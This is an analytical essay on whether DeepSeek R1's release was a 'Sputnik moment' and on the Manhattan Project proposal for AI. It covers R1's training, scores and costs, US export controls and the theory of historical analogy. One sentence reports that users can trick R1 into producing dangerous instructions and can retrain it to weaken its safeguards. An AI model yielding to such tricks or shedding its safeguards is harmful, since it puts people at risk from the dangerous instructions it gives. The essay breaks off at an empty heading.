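# The Sputnik and Manhattan Project analogies in American AI policy, 2025

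## DeepSeek R1, the Commission and the two historical events

When American officials, investors and advisers argued about artificial intelligence (AI) policy in 2024 and 2025, some compared the competition with China to the Manhattan Project or the launch of Sputnik. The Manhattan Project comparison reached Congress first. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, asked lawmakers to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for human-level AI. The Sputnik comparison spread two months later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

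| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2024 | The Commission sends its report to Congress |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Donald Trump takes office and revokes President Biden's AI order |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs a replacement order |
| January 26, 2025 | The investor Marc Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" |
| January 27, 2025 | The chip designer Nvidia loses $593 billion of its market value in a day |

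### Sputnik and the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, while the United States was still preparing its own. Sputnik was a metal sphere of about 84 kilograms with a radio transmitter, and amateurs around the world could pick up the signal. The American military worried more about the rocket, which the Soviet Union had developed as a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind, and new spending and federal agencies followed within a year. A "Sputnik moment" now means a rival's visible technical success that people take as a sign that their country is falling behind and must act.

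The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. The US Army ran it from 1942, out of fear that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, and spent about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready. The project's scientists tested one in New Mexico that July, and in August the United States dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in Japan.

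### The Commission

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. It belongs to the legislative branch and does not answer to the president. According to the Commission's *Fact Sheet*, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the Speaker and minority leader of the House each choose three of its 12 members, for two-year terms. In practice, each party's leaders fill six seats.

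The Commission's advice is not binding. Under its *Charter*, which is part of the US Code, the members must report to Congress by December 1 each year and recommend action by Congress, the president or both. They may hold hearings, take testimony and obtain information from the Defense Department and the CIA. They cannot make rules or fund programs, and the charter does not require lawmakers to vote on a recommendation or reply to it. The charter also lists eleven subjects that every report must cover. These include China's military modernization, its cyber operations and the movement of American technology to China, but the list does not name AI.

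The Commission sent its 2024 report to congressional leaders two weeks after the presidential election, but the report's contents were current only to October 11, three months before DeepSeek released R1. The Commission held six hearings that year, one of them on emerging technologies, and heard 59 expert witnesses. All 12 members voted to approve the report as a whole. It contained 32 recommendations to Congress, and the members marked ten as the most important. The first of the ten was the Manhattan Project proposal, and the second was to end duty-free treatment for online imports worth less than $800.

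The goal of the proposed program was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and there is no generally accepted test for it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. The Commission's definition of AGI includes elements of both concepts, since it starts with systems "as good as or better than" people and extends to systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

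### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek is an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, China. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, owns and funds it. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and co-founded High-Flyer.

R1 is a large language model, a program that generates text one fragment (or "token") at a time based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Its output depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Most language models of 2023 and 2024 answered immediately. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it generates a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, often including checks and restarts. This takes more time and computation per question, and it improves answers mainly in mathematics, programming and science.

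DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had described a month earlier in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which reduces the computation required. The company then trained the model by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model generates 16 answers to the same question and a program scores each one on whether the final result and the format are correct. The training method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The method then adjusts the model's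 weights to make answers like the four right ones more likely.

An early version, R1-Zero, had no human examples of reasoning to copy at this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American competition for high-school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its output was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English mid-argument. DeepSeek added further rounds of training, some of them on written examples, to produce R1.

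On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 was "on par with OpenAI-o1", the leading American reasoning model then on sale. Its published scores mostly support this claim for mathematics and code. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME problems against 79.2% for o1, and the two were within a point on a second mathematics test. R1 was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and far behind on short factual ones (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

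DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the trained parameters for free and run them on their own machines. OpenAI and most of its American competitors kept their weights private and sold access over the internet; Meta, with its Llama models, was the main exception. R1's license lets users modify the model and sell what they make from it. DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source", a slight overstatement because it did not publish its training data. By September 2025, users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

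### Chips, export controls and cost

Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run, so developers often count it in chip-hours. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones.

The US government uses export controls to restrict which advanced chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China. In October 2022 it barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a less powerful chip for the Chinese market (*DeepSeek says R1 model training cost only $294,000*, 2025). In 2023 the government barred the H800 as well.

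DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the chips before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, although US officials had earlier suspected DeepSeek of also holding unauthorized H100s. By DeepSeek's own account, the controls did constrain it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes its chief executive as saying that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

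The cost figure of just under $6 million that circulated in January 2025 was for V3, not R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million H800 hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure for R1's own training, $294,000, came out only in September 2025, alongside the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The Decoder reported that outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

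The narrow figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) put V3's size and training data into standard formulas and got about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek had reported. The reported figure was also low for its time, at one-eleventh of the hours Meta had used to train a Llama model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that Meta used 30.84 million hours on the better H100, and that its model performed no better than V3.

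### American AI regulation in January 2025

The United States had no general federal statute on AI when R1 appeared. Regulators and courts applied existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination, when an AI product fell under them. There were also a presidential order, some promises by companies and a growing body of state legislation.

President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies and relies on powers the president already has, so a successor can cancel it with a signature. Most of Biden's order assigned tasks to agencies. Its main requirement for private firms was that developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. This applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, roughly 35 times the amount that *LLM Architecture, Scaling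 Laws, and Economics* estimates for V3.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release and share information about risks. More companies joined later. The commitments were voluntary, with no specific penalty for a company that dropped them.

State legislators were busier than Congress, introducing hundreds of AI bills in 2024, many on narrow subjects such as faked images of political candidates. Colorado passed a broader law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, with duties set to begin in 2026. California's legislature passed a bill to require safety precautions from developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

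Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, but the two events were unrelated. The order was one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), where Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programs, the border and climate policy. His replacement of January 23, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is about AI alone. It imposes no new duties on AI companies and makes it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for that goal, and told them to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way.

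### The fall in Nvidia's share price

Financial markets took a week to react to R1. In that time DeepSeek's free app passed ChatGPT to top Apple's download chart, and on Sunday, January 26, Andreessen posted his comparison with Sputnik. Before trading began on Monday, Hetzner (2025) explained investors' worry in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*. Share prices rested on the assumptions that only a handful of firms could afford to build leading models and that those firms would need tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips to do it. A cheap Chinese model that anyone could copy put both assumptions in doubt.

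Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17% that day and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index by 3.1%, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Chipmakers, power suppliers and other firms with a stake in AI lost more than $1 trillion in total, Reuters reported in *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025).

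The first response in Washington mixed alarm with doubt about DeepSeek's claims. By January 29, lawmakers and companies had suggested tighter export controls, more federal money for research, and lighter regulation of the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025).

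## How a historical analogy works as an argument

To draw a policy from a past event, a speaker needs a historical analogy, which is an argument that because a past case resembles a present one in some respect, a conclusion about the past case also holds for the present one. It has four parts: the source case (the past event), the target case (the present situation), the shared feature (the respect in which they are alike), and the conclusion carried over from one to the other. In the Sputnik comparison, the source case is the Soviet launch, the target case is the release of R1, the shared feature is a rival's visible technical success, and the conclusion is that the United States is falling behind and must act. Calling R1 a Sputnik moment does not by itself favor any of the remedies that circulated in Washington in January 2025.

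The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy: S is like T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T has Q or something similar. Even when both premises are true, the conclusion may be false. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they had living creatures too. The similarities were real, but no one has confirmed life on any of those planets.

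Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a likeness between systems of relations, regardless of which things are related. The Sputnik comparison can therefore hold even though a metal sphere and a chatbot have almost nothing in common. It depends on whether DeepSeek was to its American competitors roughly what the Soviet rocket program was to the American one.

### Metaphors, slogans and legal precedents

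People often mention past events or familiar objects without arguing from them. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes three uses of analogy: to give a simple picture of something complex, to suggest a property it might have, and to support the belief that it has that property. A metaphor usually serves only the first use. Someone who calls AI "the new electricity" may only want listeners to imagine it everywhere. The metaphor becomes an argument when the speaker adds that governments should therefore regulate AI companies like power companies.

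A slogan calls for action but leaves out the comparison that would justify it. "No more Munichs," a common slogan in Cold War America, referred to the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. People used it to urge firmness against a rival without explaining what made that rival like Hitler.

A legal precedent is an analogy that carries authority. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer liable to a customer made ill by a dead snail in her bottle of ginger beer, because the maker could have foreseen the harm and she had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. Lower courts had to follow the Lords'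 ruling wherever the relevant features were present. No such rule obliges Congress to repeat what it did after Sputnik, so a historical analogy is persuasive only to the extent that the two situations are alike.

### Known likenesses, known differences and open questions

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), sorted the features of two compared cases into three groups, using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Known likenesses make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers features of the source case that no one has yet been able to check in the target. The conclusion of an analogical argument starts in the neutral group. In Reid's argument, orbits and moons were part of the positive analogy, and life was part of the neutral analogy. The thin, dry atmosphere of Mars, which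 he did not know about, now belongs to the negative analogy.

A likeness supports an analogy's conclusion only if it is relevant to that conclusion, so a longer list of likenesses does not necessarily make a stronger argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same color as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

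Hesse therefore required the shared features to be causally linked to the conclusion in the source case. She also rejected an analogy if a known difference removed something essential to that link. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

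Her causal requirement is too strict for some purposes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and the attraction to metal points. But Franklin was proposing an experiment that could prove him wrong. An official who argues from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 cannot run such an experiment, and seldom has more than a few comparable cases. A political analogy without a causal explanation therefore has much less support than Franklin's had.

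### Korea and Vietnam

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how officials use analogies under pressure by examining the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials cited several past events in those debates, and Khong considered the Korean War the most influential.

Communist North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. American-led forces drove the invaders back and advanced far into the north, at which point China sent its army. The war ended in 1953 with South Korea intact and the front line near the original border. By 1965 South Vietnam was losing to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas supported by North Vietnam, and President Lyndon Johnson had to decide how far to commit American forces.

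Khong identified six things that an analogy helps decision-makers do. Applied to Vietnam, Korea led to these answers:

| Task | Answer drawn from Korea |
|---|---|
| Define the situation | A communist north is attacking its southern neighbor |
| Set the stakes | Defeat would encourage communist attacks elsewhere |
| Suggest a remedy | Use American military force |
| Predict its success | Force saved South Korea, so it will probably work again |
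| Judge its morality | Defending a victim of aggression is right |
| Warn of its dangers | China may enter the war |

In Khong's account, the comparison with Korea helps explain the form of the American intervention in Vietnam as well as the decision to intervene. Johnson's advisers expected force to succeed, but they also remembered that China had sent its army into the Korean War. They therefore chose to increase the bombing gradually and not to invade North Vietnam.

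The analogy was weakest in how it defined the situation. In a 1963 memo on DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, the State Department official William Jorden found that men and supplies were arriving from outside, but that "the primary source of the VC manpower is the South Vietnamese population itself". In 1965 Jorden wrote the department's official case for its policy, "Aggression from the North", which denied that the war was a spontaneous local rebellion. By then North Vietnamese army units had begun to arrive, so the description was closer to the truth than it had been in 1963, but it still left out most of the guerrillas. The United States also had a United Nations mandate in Korea and none in Vietnam, as American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) points out.

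Opponents of escalation also cited Korea. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, George Ball warned that heavier bombing could bring China into the war at a point no one could identify beforehand. In Korea, he wrote, "we did not measure the threshold adequately". NYSEAN's *Americanizing The Vietnam War*, a teaching case, covers how both sides used Korea and asks students to explain why one war yielded so many contradictory "lessons".

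The American war in Vietnam lasted seven years and ended in failure. In 1968 Clark Clifford, the incoming defense secretary, asked whether 200,000 more troops would win it, and no one could be sure. According to American Diplomacy, the country's top general told him there was no military plan for victory.

It is uncertain how much the Korea analogy influenced Johnson's decisions on Vietnam. Francis Bator, who had worked on Johnson's national security staff, offers a different explanation in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*. He writes that Johnson believed Congress would never pass his domestic reforms if he backed away in Vietnam. If so, Korea may have been more a justification than a reason. Khong's evidence against such doubts is that officials also relied on the analogy in closed meetings, where they had no public to persuade. This suggests that they believed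 in the comparison, but it doesn't show that Johnson would have decided differently without it.

### A test of four questions

The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to slow such decisions down. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarizes their method. Officials first list what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone brings up a past case, they write down how it resembles the present and how it differs. May advised more discussion if they had found fewer than three of either. Officials should also ask what new evidence would change their minds about a presumption.

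Jorden's finding about Viet Cong manpower would have been an obvious entry under differences. But a list does not rank its entries, and three trivial likenesses satisfy May's rule as well as three important ones do. Hesse's causal condition helps with this, and the disagreement over Korea shows that one past case can support opposite advice. Together they lead to a test of four questions:

1. Which feature is the speaker comparing?
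2. Is it present in both cases?
3. Did that feature produce the outcome in the source case?
4. Does it favor this policy over its rivals?

In the analogy between Korea and Vietnam, the shared feature was an attack by a communist north on a non-communist south. This plainly described the Korean War, but only part of the war in Vietnam. The difference is more serious for the causal question. South Korea survived largely because its enemies were regular armies, which American forces could push back and then hold at a line. There was no such line to hold against guerrillas from southern villages. Korea gave Johnson reasons to help South Vietnam and to avoid provoking China, but no basis for choosing among the rival policies of sending troops, relying on bombing and negotiating.

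An analogy can fail this test and still have a correct conclusion, because there may be better arguments for the same policy. But the past case does not support the policy, as it seemed to. The question about rival policies is probably the easiest to overlook, since a past event can be a convincing reason to act without being a reason to choose a particular policy.

### Fifty-five analogies for AI

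People choose an analogy from many possible ones before anyone tests it. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI. Some describe what AI is (a brain, a black box) or how it works ("autocomplete on steroids"). Others describe how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal or a slave), what they use it for (a weapon, a therapist) or its side effects (pollution). Each draws attention to different policies. Maas lists nuclear weapons under "critical strategic asset", a comparison that emphasizes races between states and the technology's global spread. Comparing AI to electricity emphasizes its effects on industry and inequality.

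Maas argues that such choices influence what engineers and investors build, which effects scholars study, which issues reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and courts respond. For example, the US military treated the internet for over a decade as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea. In his account, this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. He also notes that the definition of AI affects which measurements analysts use to judge which country is ahead.

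The experimental evidence he cites is more modest. In a 2011 study, people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order policies, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health measures. Most people in both groups still favored law-and-order policies.

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons has since become much more common than the others. Maas would not look for a single correct replacement. He thinks an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more tenuous or less suitable for a purpose, and he recommends asking which other comparisons were available and which features the chosen one hides. This is reasonable advice for metaphors but too lenient for historical analogies, because they depend on factual claims about what caused a past outcome, and those claims can be false.

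### The case for analogies

Officials who gave up analogies would have little to replace them with. Donato quotes the historian Robert Crowcroft, who calls the past "our sole repository for information about what works and what does not". The lack of alternatives is especially serious for AI that could surpass people at most tasks, because no government has experience with it and a failed policy may be hard to reverse. Archaeologists sometimes use analogies for a similar reason, when they lack direct evidence. To interpret marks on the necks of ancient Peruvian pots, they looked at modern potters in the region, who use such marks to recognize their own work in a shared kiln.

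Analogies are also more reliable when the conclusion is modest. Darwin wrote that his comparison with the breeding of domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify investigating it. Similarly, a resemblance to 1957 could be a good reason to find out whether a country is falling behind, even if it is a poor reason to fund a specific program.

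Neustadt and May found a case of careful use of analogy in October 1962, when President Kennedy and his advisers were deciding how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. A comparison between a surprise American air strike and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to order a strike quickly. His advisers also considered the 1956 Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but dropped both as less instructive. Donato does not credit this use of history alone with ending the crisis. Kennedy also consulted a wide range of experts, revised his assumptions as information came in, and tried to see the situation as the Soviet leader did.

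## The claim that DeepSeek R1 was a "Sputnik moment"

Calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" could mean three things: that its success was a surprise, that it showed China had caught up with the United States or passed it, or that the United States had to act. The first two are factual claims that can be tested against evidence from 2024 and early 2025. The third is a recommendation. Those who made the comparison mostly agreed that action was needed, but they disagreed about who should act and how.

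### Who made the comparison

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His post of January 26, 2025, which Hetzner reproduced, was one sentence long, gave no argument and named no policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an earlier essay in which he opposed AI safety regulation and called Chinese "global dominance" the greatest single risk of AI. On February 6, his colleagues Sinofsky and Casado (2025) still treated the Sputnik comparison as an open question in *DeepSeek*, an episode of the firm's podcast.

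Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, used the phrase on the Senate floor on January 27, in remarks that the Congressional Record titles *Artificial Intelligence*. He attributed the comparison to others and used it to defend his own work. He said the news from China was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress, and that the country would fall behind if Congress did not lead. He asked for more of the bipartisan effort he had begun.

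President Trump told House Republicans the same day that DeepSeek was a "wake-up call" for American industries, according to Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (2025). He also called it "a positive", since a faster and cheaper way of building AI could benefit the United States too.

Alex Rampell, another partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the fullest argument in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). He called the analogy "a bit imprecise" and thought it probably understated the event. If a rocket explodes, he wrote, the next one takes a year to build, while a developer can copy software to billions of phones at once. He also expected AI to become the source of most of what people read, so whoever controlled it would influence the answers to questions about Tiananmen Square or Covid lockdowns. He recommended open models and "low regulatory burdens",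 although he credited an expensive federal program in his own account of 1957. The policy analyst Adam Thierer later argued for lighter regulation before Congress.

In the newspaper column *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, Fareed Zakaria also thought the episode was in some ways bigger than Sputnik. Sputnik came from a space program, and few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one. DeepSeek is a private company, so its success, unlike Sputnik's, is evidence about its country's industry.

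### What DeepSeek had already published

Much of what alarmed investors on January 27 had been public for a month. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 listed the chips, training time and cost, and reported scores comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. V3 beat o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's reasoning model, on one test of 500 mathematics problems. The report also disclosed that DeepSeek had used a model from an "R1 series" to train V3 in some of that model's patterns of checking and reflection.

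The methods were older still, as V3 took two of its main money-saving techniques from V2, which DeepSeek had described earlier in 2024. One uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, and the other compresses the information the model stores about text it has already processed. DeepSeek's researchers had also published R1's reinforcement learning method in a 2024 paper on mathematics. In November 2024, the company put a preview of R1 on its website and said it performed about as well as o1-preview in mathematics.

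In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, the Washington research institute CSIS reported that three other Chinese laboratories announced models in the same weeks as R1 and claimed these models matched or beat o1 on important tests. CSIS thought the Chinese government had probably coordinated the releases.

Still, many people were surprised. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that the Trump administration, like investors, "appears to have been blindsided". Some China specialists had also expected much less. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* cites an earlier prediction by Xu Chenggang of Stanford that censorship would probably keep Chinese language models from approaching ChatGPT's level.

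R1-Zero's large improvement without human examples of reasoning was new in January even to readers of the V3 report. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have influenced almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

R1 surprised the public, the markets and apparently the White House, but only partly surprised specialists. This does not weaken the comparison, because American officials also knew before October 1957 that a Soviet satellite was coming. Both events came as a shock because most people had paid little attention to the rival's published plans and results.

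### How R1 compared with American models

The claim of parity depends on which American model one compares with R1, and on which tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for both R1 and OpenAI's o1 on ten tests, and each model led on five. R1's largest lead was 2.5 percentage points, on recent programming problems, while o1 led by about 8 points on a test of editing code in several programming languages and had its largest lead on short factual questions. On a test of repairing faults in real software, R1 scored 49.2% and o1 scored 48.9%.

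Ordinary users also rated R1 highly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, R1 shared first place on January 24 with o1 and an experimental Google model. That ranking corrected for length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more accurate.

R1 had weaknesses that these results do not show. It could not use a search engine or a calculator, as Guo and colleagues acknowledged, and it sometimes reasoned at length about easy questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested DeepSeek's chatbot on questions about the news. The chatbot repeated false claims 30% of the time, compared with 40% for ten leading chatbots, and gave no answer 53% of the time, compared with 22%. Some of the non-answers were probably refusals to discuss subjects that the Chinese government restricts.

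In mathematics and most programming, R1 could fairly be called level with the best reasoning model then on sale, but it was not ahead of American AI in general. In December 2024, OpenAI had already announced much higher scores for o3, its unreleased successor to o1. OpenAI had also sold the first reasoning model of this kind, in September 2024, so DeepSeek was catching up with an American product a few months old. When Sputnik was launched in October 1957, by contrast, the United States had not yet put a satellite in orbit.

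Another doubt was whether DeepSeek had reached o1's level independently. Researchers at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had saved time and computation by training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, R1's scores would partly reflect American work. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though R1's base model had been trained on web pages that included some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's output, but he thought it probably hadn't needed to, because other laboratories had obtained good results by repeating DeepSeek's method.

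### What the cost figures cover

R1's low cost did more than its scores to cause the alarm. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 and R1 break down by stage as follows:

| Training stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
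| Written examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1 is the combined cost of the last three stages. Quoting it alone understates the cost of R1. It is a small fraction of the total because R1 started from a model that had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

Even the total covers only successful runs. R1-Zero trained on 512 chips for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80. Multiplying chips by hours gives almost exactly the chip-hours in the table, so the total excludes failed attempts and the smaller model that DeepSeek first used to test the method on other chips. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips instead of renting them.

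DeepSeek's savings were still real. Rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Scientific American. Part of the difference came from DeepSeek doing much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which roughly halves the computation for each step. But many people in January 2025 compared the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with the entire budgets of American companies, including their data centers, instead of with the cost of another training run. This made the Chinese advantage look much larger than it was.

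### A private company and a public model

Sputnik's rocket came from a secret military program, while R1 came from a private company that published its methods and gave away the model. Some Americans doubted this description, including the entrepreneur Neal Khosla, who posted on January 24 that DeepSeek was a Chinese state operation that faked its low costs to damage American AI. Rampell was unconvinced because China has so many people with the mathematical training the work requires, and the later evidence on costs also counts against Khosla's claim.

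R1 gave China no new means of attacking the United States comparable to a missile. Guo and colleagues do warn that users can trick the model into producing dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that anyone who downloads it can retrain it to weaken its safeguards. But anyone in any country could misuse the model in these ways, and American open-weight models carry the same risks.

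Publishing R1 also benefited American engineers by helping them close part of the gap that the model had revealed. They could inspect R1 and build their own copy within a week, which they could not do with the Soviet rocket after Sputnik. This is why Rampell called R1 a gift.

DeepSeek also depended on an American company, Nvidia, for its chips, while the Soviet rocket program had no such dependence. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, because Washington could restrict later chip sales to slow DeepSeek down, and Eisenhower had no similar way to slow the Soviets in 1957.

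### A change in perception

The phrase "Sputnik moment" fits R1 best if it means an event that changes how a country sees a rival, regardless of the technology's capability. Sputnik did little except transmit a beep, and it mattered largely because of what Americans concluded from it.

Several sources describe an earlier belief that China was better at copying or commercializing technology than inventing it. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Chinese commentators themselves asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) cites a technology industry saying that America goes "from zero to one" and China "from one to 100", meaning that Americans invent and the Chinese commercialize. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the American AI company Perplexity, told CNBC after R1's release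 that people usually thought the Chinese were only good at copying, and that this was changing.

o1 came first, but R1 was still good evidence against the belief that only a few American companies could build such models. A country that can match the leader within months, with worse chips, is a serious competitor. On this reading, Andreessen was right to call R1 a Sputnik moment, and investors who had held that belief had good reason to reconsider.

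However, a change in perception can go too far. In the late 1950s, many Americans came to believe in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. R1 could likewise have changed some minds too much. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* took roughly this view, arguing that the release caused alarm but was not a turning point in the competition. CSIS also did not call R1 a Sputnik moment, but warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could be one if Washington did not adapt.

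### Malik's objection and other comparisons

Kenan Malik (2025) rejected the comparison in his Observer column, *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*. He argued that Sputnik was a first for humanity, whereas R1 was no technical advance on existing chatbots and made the same kinds of mistakes. In his view, R1 changed the economics of AI by showing that a company could match the best models with less computing power and money, and it removed some of the mystique that Silicon Valley had built around the technology. He thought the phrase revealed more about American anxieties than about DeepSeek, because people would have celebrated R1 without the global panic if a group at an American university had made it.

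Malik's point about firsts is sound, but he went too far in denying any technical advance, since many researchers went on to use R1's training method. His university example is also weaker than it looks, because Americans would not have panicked in 1957 either if the United States had launched the first satellite. Both events alarmed people because a rival was responsible, so Malik has identified a similarity between R1 and Sputnik. He is more persuasive when he warns that people who worried about privacy and censorship because R1 was Chinese could overlook the same problems in American products.

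If the economics mattered most, Ford's Model T is a closer match than Sputnik. The Model T, introduced in 1908, was neither the first car nor the best, but it became cheap enough for ordinary households to buy. The comparison raises questions about who will use AI once it is cheap and what will happen to companies that sell expensive versions. But it involves no foreign rival, so it doesn't explain why senators were discussing DeepSeek's chatbot.

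Rampell proposed James Watt's steam engine as an analogy. Watt's engine needed less coal for the same work, but Britain burned far more coal because people found many new uses for steam. Economists call this the Jevons effect. If it applies to AI, cheaper models will increase demand for chips, whereas the investors who sold Nvidia's shares feared that demand would fall. The steam engine analogy also does not require judging which country is ahead.

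### How Americans and Chinese interpreted the same model

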